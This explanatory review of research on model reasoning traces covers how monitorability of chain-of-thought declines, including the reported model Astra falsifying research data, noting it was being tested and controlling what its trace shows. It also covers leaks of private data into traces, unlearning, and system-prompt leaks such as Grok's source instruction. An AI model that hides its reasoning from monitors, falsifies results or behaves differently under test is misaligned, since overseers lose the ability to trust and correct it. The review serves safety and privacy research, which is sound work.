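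That limit may be less strict than it sounds. The monitor in this test checked for any irrelevant maths, so a single out-of-place equation could trigger an alert. In real sabotage, much of the necessary reasoning might also be needed for the legitimate job. For example, a model could work out in its trace how a company's servers were connected without revealing that the information was for sabotage.

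OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was better behaved than Sol. In one simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour. But alerts would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor caught half as many cases. Results from Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, are more useful here because they don't depend on a monitor. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research job, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates as strong evidence either, because Astra's traces often contained remarks that it was being tested.

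### Solving problems without a trace

*No-CoT capability* is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Researchers often express it as a *time horizon*, which is how long people need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI includes a measurement by UK AISI on maths competition problems, in which Astra's time horizon without a trace was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes.

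That is an almost ninefold increase from one model to the next. UK AISI warned that the figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different and broader set of tasks, puts the time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra solved so many of the tasks that the researchers couldn't be more precise. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the time horizon would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

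Because the two estimates agree, contamination is less likely to be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that Astra can do half an hour of any kind of work without a reasoning trace. A competition problem includes all the information the model needs and requires only a short answer. To attack a computer network, a model has to find things out and react to them, so it leaves a record of its actions even if it writes no reasoning.

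The increase also doesn't conflict with the proofs about transformers and serial steps, which don't establish how long a task must be before a model needs to write out its steps. Training may find ways to do more of the work in parallel or to recognise a shortcut. As a result, fewer tasks now force a model to write reasoning that a monitor could read.

Baker and colleagues had anticipated this in 2025. Larger models do more computation for each token, they reasoned, and may need to write less to reach the same performance. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported evidence for part of this idea from OpenAI's own models. They found that no-CoT capability improved as base models reached lower *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

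perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. A developer can therefore make its models harder to monitor just by pretraining them well, without rewarding or penalising a trace.

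### Controlling what the trace contains

*CoT controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace should or should not contain. In a typical test, a model must solve a science problem without using certain relevant words in its trace, or while reasoning only in lowercase letters. OpenAI uses a suite called CoT-Control, which has more than 13,000 such tasks.

In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had trouble controlling their reasoning traces. Larger models had more control, but control declined when models reasoned for longer and when they received further training after pretraining. OpenAI judged that models' ability to control their traces was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

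Six months later, Astra was far better at controlling its reasoning trace. OpenAI compared traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, because longer traces are harder to control.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

UK AISI's test gave higher figures for both newer models, 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's cover only traces in one range of lengths, but both organisations found a large increase. UK AISI also found that Astra's control became much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning.

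The effect of reinforcement learning seems to have changed as well. In the March study, further training reduced controllability, but Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning. Pachocki and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can both raise controllability, though results from the earlier models show that reinforcement learning doesn't always do so.

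OpenAI is still investigating why controllability rose in Astra. It is fairly confident that the cause was not significant direct grading of the traces, and it found that controllability rose together with the ability to solve problems without a trace. The two are plausibly linked because a model that doesn't need its trace to solve a problem can fill the trace with whatever the instruction calls for. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt asked an obscure factual question and told the model not to reason about it in the trace. The two older models discussed the question anyway, while Astra described a quiet room with a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

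A controllability test measures how well a model can control its trace when asked. A model could do this very well and never use that control unprompted to conceal anything, so a rise in controllability doesn't by itself mean that monitors will catch less. Pachocki and colleagues call both controllability and no-CoT capability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers build more intelligent systems.

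High controllability also makes the monitorability tests less trustworthy. A trace-only monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI told the model to be less monitorable than when it told the model to be more so. The instruction made little difference with Sol. If a model could recognise a monitorability test and had a reason to appear open, the test might overstate how open it was the rest of the time. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could make itself appear more open on request, since telling it to be more monitorable didn't raise its score above the normal level.

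### Networks that reason between the words

Developers can also change the network so that it does more of its reasoning without text. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that *latent reasoning* models, which run their layers repeatedly on their own internal state, might not need to write out any of their reasoning. They suggested that developers who choose such a design explain the decision publicly.

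In September 2026, press reports said that Astra uses a limited form of this idea called *recurrent depth*, in which some layers run more than once before the network produces a token. Such a model still writes a trace in words, but it can do more serial computation between one word and the next. OpenAI doesn't describe the design in the system card, but it says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain why Astra's controllability is different.

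That statement covers controllability, but recurrent depth probably affects no-CoT capability more directly. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing a trace. This doesn't show how much of Astra's improvement came from its architecture, and their perplexity result suggests that better pretraining could account for some of it. Outsiders can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining without a version of Astra that has the same training but an ordinary architecture.

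The reports set off a public argument. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. He also signed the 2025 appeal with Korbak. The article also reports that, under the European Union's code of practice, the evaluations its signatories asked developers to publish become part of a filing to the EU's AI Office.

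### How far the decline goes

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Two of his reasons were that models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and much smarter even when they don't write it out. The third was that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning around them.

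Most of the detailed evidence still concerns one company's models, and much of it comes from tests that instruct the model to misbehave. UK AISI has a wider view because it tests advanced models from several developers before their release. Its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on the properties the institute had tracked since then. Many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

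Traces that are hard to read may be one of the next problems. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's raw traces, but they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. A reader with the right background would probably understand some of these phrases. The institute also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning might become less legible later in a long task, when a monitor has the most text to read.

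The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training explicitly for monitorability improved it, including in models where it had already declined. OpenAI is working on monitors that read the network's internal activity. It has also said that it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't published, without new ways to show that its models are well behaved.

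For now, monitors that read the full context work best. When OpenAI released Astra, it began running one on all outside use of the model that involves tools. This monitor reads the full traces and the results of every tool, including any customer emails, files and records that the model has opened. Monitors outside the company normally receive only summaries of the trace, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

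## Does private information from the prompt end up in the trace?

Experiments since 2025 have found that reasoning models often copy private details from the prompt into their traces, even when instructed not to. A monitor that reads a full trace also reads any private details copied into it.

### Contextual privacy

Suppose an assistant with access to its user's health record is booking her a table at a restaurant. It should mention her peanut allergy, because the kitchen needs to know. It shouldn't mention her HIV medication, although it probably should when it books her a doctor's appointment.

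Researchers call this standard *contextual privacy*. Whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the setting, the recipient and the purpose. The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, for example). Changing any one of these can make an appropriate flow inappropriate.

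Private information can also reach other people through the trace. The assistant might write in its trace that the user takes HIV medication but that the restaurant doesn't need to know this, and then tell the restaurant only about the allergy. An engineer looking into a failed booking may still read about the medication in the trace. Companies commonly log traces and display them in developers' dashboards, according to *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026).

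### How often models copy private data

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested 13 models with downloadable weights as personal assistants. Eight were reasoning models and five were ordinary ones. (The published version has 17 models, and adds OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet for one test.)

The researchers generated 20 fictional user profiles with 26 fields each, such as age, address, medications and favourite food. They also wrote eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Each prompt gave the model one profile and one scenario and asked for one field, for a total of 4,160 prompts (20 × 26 × 8). The model was supposed to share the field only if the scenario called for it. The prompt also told it to write placeholders in its trace instead of real values.

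The reasoning models rarely used the placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5.4% of its traces, and the other seven models in about 1% or less. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and in about half for most models. The lowest and highest rates came from s1 and s1.1, which the same team built from the same base model, so size can't explain the difference.

These percentages show how often models ignored the instruction about placeholders, which isn't quite the same as how often they violated contextual privacy. They seem to cover all prompts, including those where the model should have shared the value. For example, if a model writes the user's age in its trace and then properly gives it to a doctor, the trace still counts toward the percentage.

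The researchers read 100 leaking traces and 100 leaking answers and labelled the causes by hand. Plain recollection accounted for 74.8% of the leaks in traces, meaning that the model wrote down the value of a field the prompt asked for, as in "The user's age is 34." In another 16.5% the model recalled several fields, and in 6.8% it referred to the user by name. Green and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

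Leaks in answers had different causes. Most often (39.8%), the model misjudged what the situation required. In other cases it decided that a field was less sensitive than the rest (15.6%) or trusted whoever was asking (10.9%). A model that stopped copying values into its trace might therefore be no better at deciding what to share.

Much of the private information that models repeat in their traces also seems unnecessary. A model can decide whether a restaurant needs to know someone's age without knowing what the age is. For some fields it does need the value, such as allergies, because a peanut allergy matters to a restaurant and a penicillin allergy doesn't.

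### Longer reasoning protects the answer and fills the trace

Green and colleagues then made three of the reasoning models write longer traces. Whenever a model produced the end marker early, software replaced it with a phrase such as "But, wait", and the model continued until it had written a set number of tokens.

On average, raising this budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens increased the share of answers that gave away nothing inappropriate by 9.85 percentage points, but it also increased the share of traces that used private data by 12.35 points. The researchers think the models went over the user's data again, reconsidered their earlier decisions and became less likely to share anything. Two of the three models also withheld more of what they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points.

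The inserted phrases may be part of the cause. "But, wait" implies that the model's last decision was wrong, so a model that reasons at length without inserted phrases might not become as cautious.

Whether longer reasoning improves privacy overall depends on who sees the trace. Suppose every answer reaches an outsider, and a trace reaches one with probability q. For every 100 prompts, the longer budget then changes the expected number of exposures by:

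12.35q − 9.85

The result is negative, meaning fewer exposures, when q is below about 0.8. This crude calculation treats all leaks as equally harmful and counts a fact twice if it appears in both the trace and the answer, but it suggests that longer reasoning helps a company that keeps its traces in a restricted log. It may not help a company that shows the trace to everyone who gets the answer.

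Evidence on whether reasoning makes answers more private is mixed. On the 4,160 prompts, six of the eight reasoning models gave less private answers than their ordinary counterparts. But when Green and colleagues had the models carry out tasks on simulated websites, seven of the eight were more private than their counterparts. *Loose Lips* (2026) measured what one AI agent told another and found that Qwen3 8B leaked 2.2% of the time with reasoning on and 1.8% with it off. With reasoning on, it also shared about a fifth more of what the task required, so it may have leaked more because it shared more information overall.

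The content of a model's reasoning may affect how much private information it leaks more than the length does. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason explicitly about contextual integrity reduced leaks in their outputs but made the models less helpful.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, found a much larger effect in the other direction. Across six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the leakage rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. But the prompts asked for the private details outright and required the model to write its steps as part of its output, so the result may not apply to the traces that reasoning models write by default. A longer reasoning budget increased leakage in some model families and reduced it in others.

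### Spills and anonymised traces

A model can also put its reasoning in the answer by accident. In one of Green and colleagues' restaurant bookings, the prompt included a request for the user's age. R1 reasoned with a placeholder, as instructed, and refused to give the age. It then started reasoning again in the answer, where it wrote that the user's age was 41 but that a placeholder would be fine, and refused a second time.

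Reasoning from the trace appeared in the answer in 5.55% of outputs on average, including 6.0% for R1 and 26.4% for s1. These figures come from searching answers for phrases that often begin a trace, such as "Okay" and "Alright", so they include cases where no private data leaked.

Green and colleagues also tried removing private data from the trace before the model answered. In their method, RANA (short for "reason, anonymise, answer"), the model writes its trace as usual. GPT-4o-mini then finds the personal details, the software swaps them for placeholders, and the model answers after reading the edited trace. On average, the privacy of the models' answers improved by 3.13 points, but the models also shared 8.13 points less of what they should have shared.

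The averages combine very different results from individual models. R1-Llama-70B lost 15 points of usefulness and gained 3 points of privacy, while s1.1 lost 3 points of usefulness and gained 10 points of privacy. DeepSeek-R1 gained 5 points of usefulness, and its privacy didn't change.

In a further experiment, the researchers put one version of a fact in the prompt, such as "Female", and changed the model's copy of it in the trace to "Woman". R1 and another model, QwQ, consistently used the version from the prompt in their answers. These two models therefore didn't rely on the copy in the trace, at least for the gender and phone number fields. This helps explain why replacing the copy with a placeholder had little effect on what they shared.

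RANA also does more for privacy than the 3.13 points suggest, because they cover only the answers. Its main effect is on the trace, where it leaves only the details that the detector missed. However, the model still writes the original trace first, and in this experiment another company's model had to read it.

### Other people's records

The profiles in *Leaky Thoughts* belonged to the assistant's own user. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested newer open models on records about other people. The tests simulated a hospital portal, a tax office and three other services. The operator's instructions included three fictional records, one for the logged-in user and two for other people, and a rule never to disclose anyone else's data. The user then asked for another person's data, either directly or by a trick, such as giving a wrong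 number and asking the model to correct it.

Every model sometimes withheld a record in its answer but repeated it in its trace.

| Model, with reasoning on | Leaked in the answer | Leaked only in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% |

Someone who tested only the answers would rate Olmo 3.1 and Gemma 4 31B as equally safe. Reasoning could also make a model look safer than it was. When Otroshi Shahreza turned on reasoning for Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that leaked protected data fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies contained protected data in either the trace or the answer.

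He then added an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning. It didn't significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any of the seven models he tested, and in one they became more common. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treat such leaks as a failure to follow instructions inside the trace, which further training can reduce.

The models copied far less when the question had nothing to do with anyone's data. When the user asked about opening hours, no model repeated another person's record in more than 8% of its replies. When the user asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think did so in 32% of its replies, and the other six models in 7% or fewer. This fits the finding that most leaks in traces are plain recollection. It also suggests that the rates in *Leaky Thoughts*, where every prompt asked for a personal detail, are higher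 than they would be in everyday use.

Reasoning about a record can reveal a secret even if the answer doesn't contain it. In Otroshi Shahreza's test, a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. For most people without a diagnosis, it answered with a plain "no". The model checked the diagnosis in its trace before deciding whether to refuse. If half the people in the records have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a given person has one from 50% to 75%. A filter that scans answers for names, numbers or diagnoses would find nothing to block in the refusal.

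### Secrets assembled from harmless pieces

In these tests, the prompt already contained the secret, but an assistant that uses several tools can also infer a secret by combining their results, even when no single result reveals it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare her weekly expense report. Her bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and her calendar has a matching lunch. Her contacts list the person she met as a recruiter for a competitor, and her search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant infers that she may be looking for a new job and says so in the report, which goes to her manager.

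Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 fictional tasks of this kind. In each, the sensitive conclusion could be drawn only by combining two to five tool results. The model had to use all of those results to complete the task, but it didn't need to state the conclusion. Four models attempted every task with reasoning on, which gave 4,000 pairs of traces and answers.

| | Answer stated the conclusion | Answer did not |
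|---|---|---|
| Trace stated the conclusion | 2,855 | 440 |
| Trace did not | 402 | 303 |

With reasoning off, the same four models stated the conclusion in 89.4% of their answers. Reasoning lowered this to 81.4%, but the conclusion appeared in the trace or the answer in 3,697 of the 4,000 pairs, or 92.4%. As with Qwen3 8B, reasoning made the answers more private but exposed more information overall.

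Someone monitoring only the traces would have missed the 402 cases in which only the answer stated the conclusion, or about 12% of the leaks in answers. At least 131 of these cases came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stated the conclusion in 80.8% of its answers but only 67.7% of its traces. Google's interface returned summaries instead of raw traces for the earlier Gemini 2.5 models. If it did the same for 3.5 Flash, the raw traces may have contained some of the missing conclusions.

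Instructions to protect privacy helped only somewhat. With reasoning on, the most effective instruction was to include only what the task required, and the models still stated the secret in 69.8% of their answers. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't measure how common such leaks are in real use, because they designed every task so that the pieces of information added up to a secret.

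### How far the results can be trusted

All the people in these experiments are fictional, which protects real people but makes the data unusually tidy. A profile with 26 labelled fields is easy to copy from, whereas an assistant with access to someone's email might have to find the same facts in years of messages. The experiments show that models will copy private data from the prompt, but not how often real assistants do so.

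Most of the models studied have downloadable weights, because researchers usually can't see the raw traces of closed models. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from a closed model in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a model was allowed to reveal a secret only to a user who gave the right password. When users didn't give it, Gemini 2.5 Flash never revealed the secret or the password in its answers, but the trace summaries that Google's interface returned often contained the password. In one case, the model refused a user who had forgotten the password to a campfire story, but the summary above the refusal included the password.

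Automated judges are less reliable for traces than for answers. Otroshi Shahreza used fixed rules to detect leaks and compared the results with the verdicts of two language models. The models agreed with the rules on about 95% of answers, but on only 85% and 74% of traces. The disagreement was partly over what counts as a leak. If the user's question names a diagnosis and the trace repeats it, the models might label that a leak, but the rules were designed to exclude it. Green and colleagues used a language model to extract personal data from the text and then looked for exact matches in the profile, which could miss a paraphrase. Qiao and colleagues assessed whether a text implied a conclusion, which is harder than checking whether it contains a number. People manually checked 30% of the tasks and agreed with the automated labels for completion and leakage 90.3% of the time.

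### Is it a leak if nobody sees the trace?

Contextual privacy concerns flows of information from a sender to a recipient. If a trace is stored only on the system that already holds the prompt, no new person has received anything. Anyone who can open the trace can probably also read the user's age in the prompt. On this view, most of the percentages for traces measure potential rather than actual leakage.

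Otroshi Shahreza nevertheless counts the trace as output, because an interface may display it, a log may keep it and software may pass it into the next turn of the conversation. Ahrend and colleagues also count anyone who later gains access to stored traces as a possible reader. Treating the trace as output makes most sense when people who can't see the prompt can read the trace. For example, a patient using a hospital portal can't normally read the operator's instructions, so if those instructions contain another patient's record, displaying the trace could reveal it to her.

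A model can also repeat private data from an earlier trace after the original record is removed. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other person's record after the first turn, left the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, and then had the user ask what the model had found. In conversations where the record had appeared in the first trace but not the first answer, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of it in 8 of 57 cases and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The other models almost never repeated any of it.

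Inferences are a harder case, because the trace may be the first written record of them. The employee's bank, calendar, contacts and search history each contain a detail that is harmless on its own, but the assistant could combine them to infer that she is looking for a job. If it leaves this out of the report, her manager won't learn it there. But if the trace mentions it, the company's log now contains a statement about her that was in none of her own records, and deleting those records wouldn't remove it.

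## Can a trace reveal training data or hidden instructions?

Besides what the user wrote, a trace can contain information from the model's weights or from the *system prompt*, the operator's instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anyone who has the system prompt can check whether a trace quotes it, but facts and rules can't be looked up in the weights that way, so leaks from training are harder to study.

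### What models memorise

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training examples from OpenAI's GPT-2, including some that appeared in only one document. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), larger models memorise more, repeated passages are more likely to be memorised, and longer prompts make memorised text easier to extract. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that estimates of the share of training sequences a model memorises range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the extraction method.

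Models memorise some personal details. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training documents. When given the text that came before each one, the model Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest model in the same family reproduced 2.7%.

That test needs the original document, which most users don't have. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, therefore compared it with more ordinary use. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, the longest passage that a model's output shared with its training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens, compared with 13 to 18 when the prompt was an ordinary sentence that wasn't in the training data. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much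 training text as they did when given the start of a training document, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

All of these experiments used models that don't write reasoning traces. A trace could plausibly make memorised text easier to extract, because it adds to the model's context. Few studies have tested directly whether traces disclose memorised personal data. Most privacy tests of reasoning models put the data in the prompt. Ahrend and colleagues limited their study to details in the prompt, and the privacy test in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives the model the names and details of five people before asking about one of them.

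*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test. It studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a small model whose developers published the maths questions they used for reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model only the opening of its usual prompt format, 100,000 times. It typically wrote a question, then a trace, then an answer, and some of the questions matched training questions word for word. This was surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the answer and doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the question. Yet the probability the model assigned to some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during reinforcement learning.

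The leak in that experiment was in the question. The training data contained no traces, so the trace was new text.

### Facts that unlearning leaves in the trace

There is more evidence about facts that developers have tried to remove. Retraining a large model without certain documents is expensive, so developers use unlearning, which trains the existing model a little further. They choose a *forget set* of material to remove and a *retain set* of material to keep, and minimise a combined loss:

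total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss

Here γ controls how much weight the training puts on preserving everything else. In RMU, a common method, the forget loss pushes the network's internal activity towards a random pattern on text from the forget set. The retain loss keeps the activity on other text close to what it was before.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied the unlearning method RMU to two reasoning models and tested them on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to classify the traces, and counted a trace as leaking if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right one.

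| | 8B model: right answers | 8B model: leaking traces | 14B model: right answers | 14B model: leaking traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.8% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| After RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| After R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |

Between a fifth and a third of the traces still contained something relevant after RMU. The answers alone would suggest that RMU had nearly succeeded, because their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. However, the definition of a leak is broad enough to include a model ruling out one wrong option by luck.

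Wang, Fan and colleagues developed R²MU, in the last row, in response. It applies the random-pattern loss to both the forget set and the model's reasoning about it, and adds worked maths solutions to the material to keep. The 8B model scored 0% on all three reasoning benchmarks without those solutions. With them, it solved 84.2% of the problems on one maths benchmark, compared with 86.0% before unlearning.

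Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) ran a cleaner test in *R-TOFU*, using facts the model could have learned from only one place. They took 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, from an earlier benchmark called TOFU. They added a reasoning trace for each question, trained a reasoning model on the result, and then tried to make it forget some of the authors. When they tried to remove two authors by training the model to replace only the answers with "I don't know", it scored 0.92 out of 1 for forgetting in its answers and 0.08 in its traces.

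These scores combine several measures of similarity to the original text, so 0.08 doesn't mean that 92% of the traces leaked. A low score is also expected, because nothing in that training discouraged the old traces. The result still matters because a company asked to delete someone's data might train its model to decline questions about that person, test only the answers, and wrongly conclude that the data is gone.

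Skipping the trace doesn't solve the problem either. When Yoon and colleagues forced unlearned models to answer with an empty or very short trace, facts that had seemed forgotten sometimes came back in the answers. After four rounds of training, one method appeared to have removed all of these facts when the model reasoned normally, but they still showed up when its reasoning was skipped or cut short.

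### Whether the fixes remove anything

A later test makes R²MU's near-perfect figures less impressive. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, ran R²MU on the invented authors and found that the facts were absent from the model's answers and almost entirely absent from its traces. But the model's reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of the questions about forgotten authors. In their example, the model repeated fragments of text indefinitely and never reached an answer.

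The original study could have missed this because its judge counted a trace as successful if it contained irrelevant content, which includes gibberish. The maths benchmarks wouldn't have revealed it because they contained no questions from the forget set. R²MU may also have needed different settings for the new task, since Wang, Fan and colleagues say it is hard to tune.

Maccoby and Wang also retested older methods. The one that did best on the smallest forget set, which covered two authors, trains the model to reason its way to "I don't know". It kept the facts out of 67.5% of answers on that set, but only 16.5% when the set covered 20 authors.

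Their own method, REDaCT, doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace. At the first sentence that reveals a fact the model is meant to forget, the software cuts the trace, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets it continue. No answer leaked these facts, and the traces scored at least 0.977 out of 1 for forgetting on direct questions. However, the facts remain in the weights, and the model still writes the leaking sentence before the software removes it. REDaCT may be enough for a company that serves the model itself, but anyone who runs the weights without the classifier can recover the facts.

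A refusal can also reveal information. Li, Chen and Ding (2026) point out in *CiPO* that if a model consistently refuses questions about one person, an outsider can infer that someone asked for that person's data to be removed. They therefore train the model to give a different, false answer. The model first makes up the answer and then writes reasoning that leads to it, and these examples become the preferred responses in training. This may protect the person, but it also teaches the model to write traces that argue for an invented conclusion, which is a problem for readers who rely on traces.

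A reasoning model might also infer an unlearned fact from related facts it retains. If unlearning removed a novelist's birthplace but not her school or the town it was in, the model could reach a good guess in a few written steps. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for this kind of recovery, because a fact that seems to be gone when tested with one form of question may still be recoverable from related facts.

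Much of this evidence comes from small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and from the same set of 200 invented authors. *STaR* (2026), another unlearning method, also uses that set. A real person's details would be scattered through the training data in many forms and would probably be harder to remove. The studies give good reason to test traces as well as answers after unlearning, but they don't show how often commercial models leak facts that their developers tried to remove.

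### An instruction that turned out to be real

System prompts leak into traces more directly, because their text is in the model's context. In one of their password tests, Sam and colleagues wrote a prompt telling Qwen-3 14B not to reveal a project's name without a password. The trace contained the name, the password and an accurate paraphrase of the rule. The researchers could check the paraphrase against the prompt they had written, but members of the public usually can't make that comparison.

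The best-known public case involves Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, soon after its release, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. Some saw traces that cited an instruction about sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once, but Grok was mentioning Trump again by the time the report came out on 23 February.

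According to eWeek, another user got the instruction without relying on the trace, by asking Grok to print all the instructions it followed when finding sources for the question. The list included "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

A chatbot can make up such a list, and The Decoder (2025) at first treated the reports as unconfirmed. Later that day, Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out. In a post that the Latin Times reproduced, he added that xAI deliberately doesn't protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok.

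The company's confirmation settles that the instruction existed. It doesn't settle who was responsible, since outsiders have only xAI's account of that.

In May 2025, xAI blamed another unauthorised change for Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide", and said it would publish the system prompt on GitHub. A public prompt makes traces much less important as evidence of a model's instructions. In July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. People could argue about the wording and effect of these instructions without first having to decide whether a chatbot had hallucinated them.

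### Policies that may not exist

Anyone who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models can read their raw traces, and readers soon noticed that the traces often contain discussion of a "policy".

In August 2025, a Hacker News user asked one of OpenAI's OSS models for a limerick about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. The trace included a statement that the model needed to obey the policy and a question about whether the topic was disallowed. In *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk*, the user, busssard (2025), took this as a sign that OpenAI had a rule about the basilisk.

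A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to compare unusual requests with a policy. Developers can train this habit deliberately, as in *deliberative alignment*, a method OpenAI published in 2024 that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules without needing them in the prompt. A model trained this way might write "Is this disallowed?" in response to almost anything, so the question gives little evidence about whether any rule mentions the basilisk.

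Some policies in traces seem to be made up. An informal post, *When a reasoning model uses CoT as a tool*, describes gpt-oss traces that justify a refusal by citing policy violations invented by the model. OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem in gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a policy the customer supplies. Its technical report on these models has a section on hallucinated chains of thought, and according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the company warns that the reasoning can contain content that doesn't reflect the actual policy.

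This is stronger evidence than the forum posts, because the customer wrote the policy and can compare it with the trace. It also means a model can misstate a rule even when its context contains the correct one.

### How to check what a trace says about its instructions

When a model writes "my instructions forbid this" in its trace, it may be quoting a real instruction, describing a habit from training or inventing a rule. A reader can't tell which from the wording alone. Grok's instruction was real even though it sounded implausible, and a plausible-sounding rule about a well-known thought experiment is probably not real.

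The best evidence that a trace reveals a hidden instruction is a match with the actual prompt. Even then, the instruction may not have caused the answer. Testing this requires removing the instruction and asking again, as in a hint test. xAI did something close to this when it reversed the change, and Grok went back to naming Trump. One answer before and one after would be weak evidence on their own, since answers vary, but they are consistent with the company's confirmation.

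If nobody outside the company has the prompt, repeated runs can help. Each run should be a new conversation, and the question shouldn't mention the suspected rule, because a model can simply repeat what the user suggested. If the same wording keeps appearing, the model is probably not making it up afresh each time. For n independent runs that all contain the rule, the evidence favours one explanation over another by a factor of:

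(a / b)ⁿ

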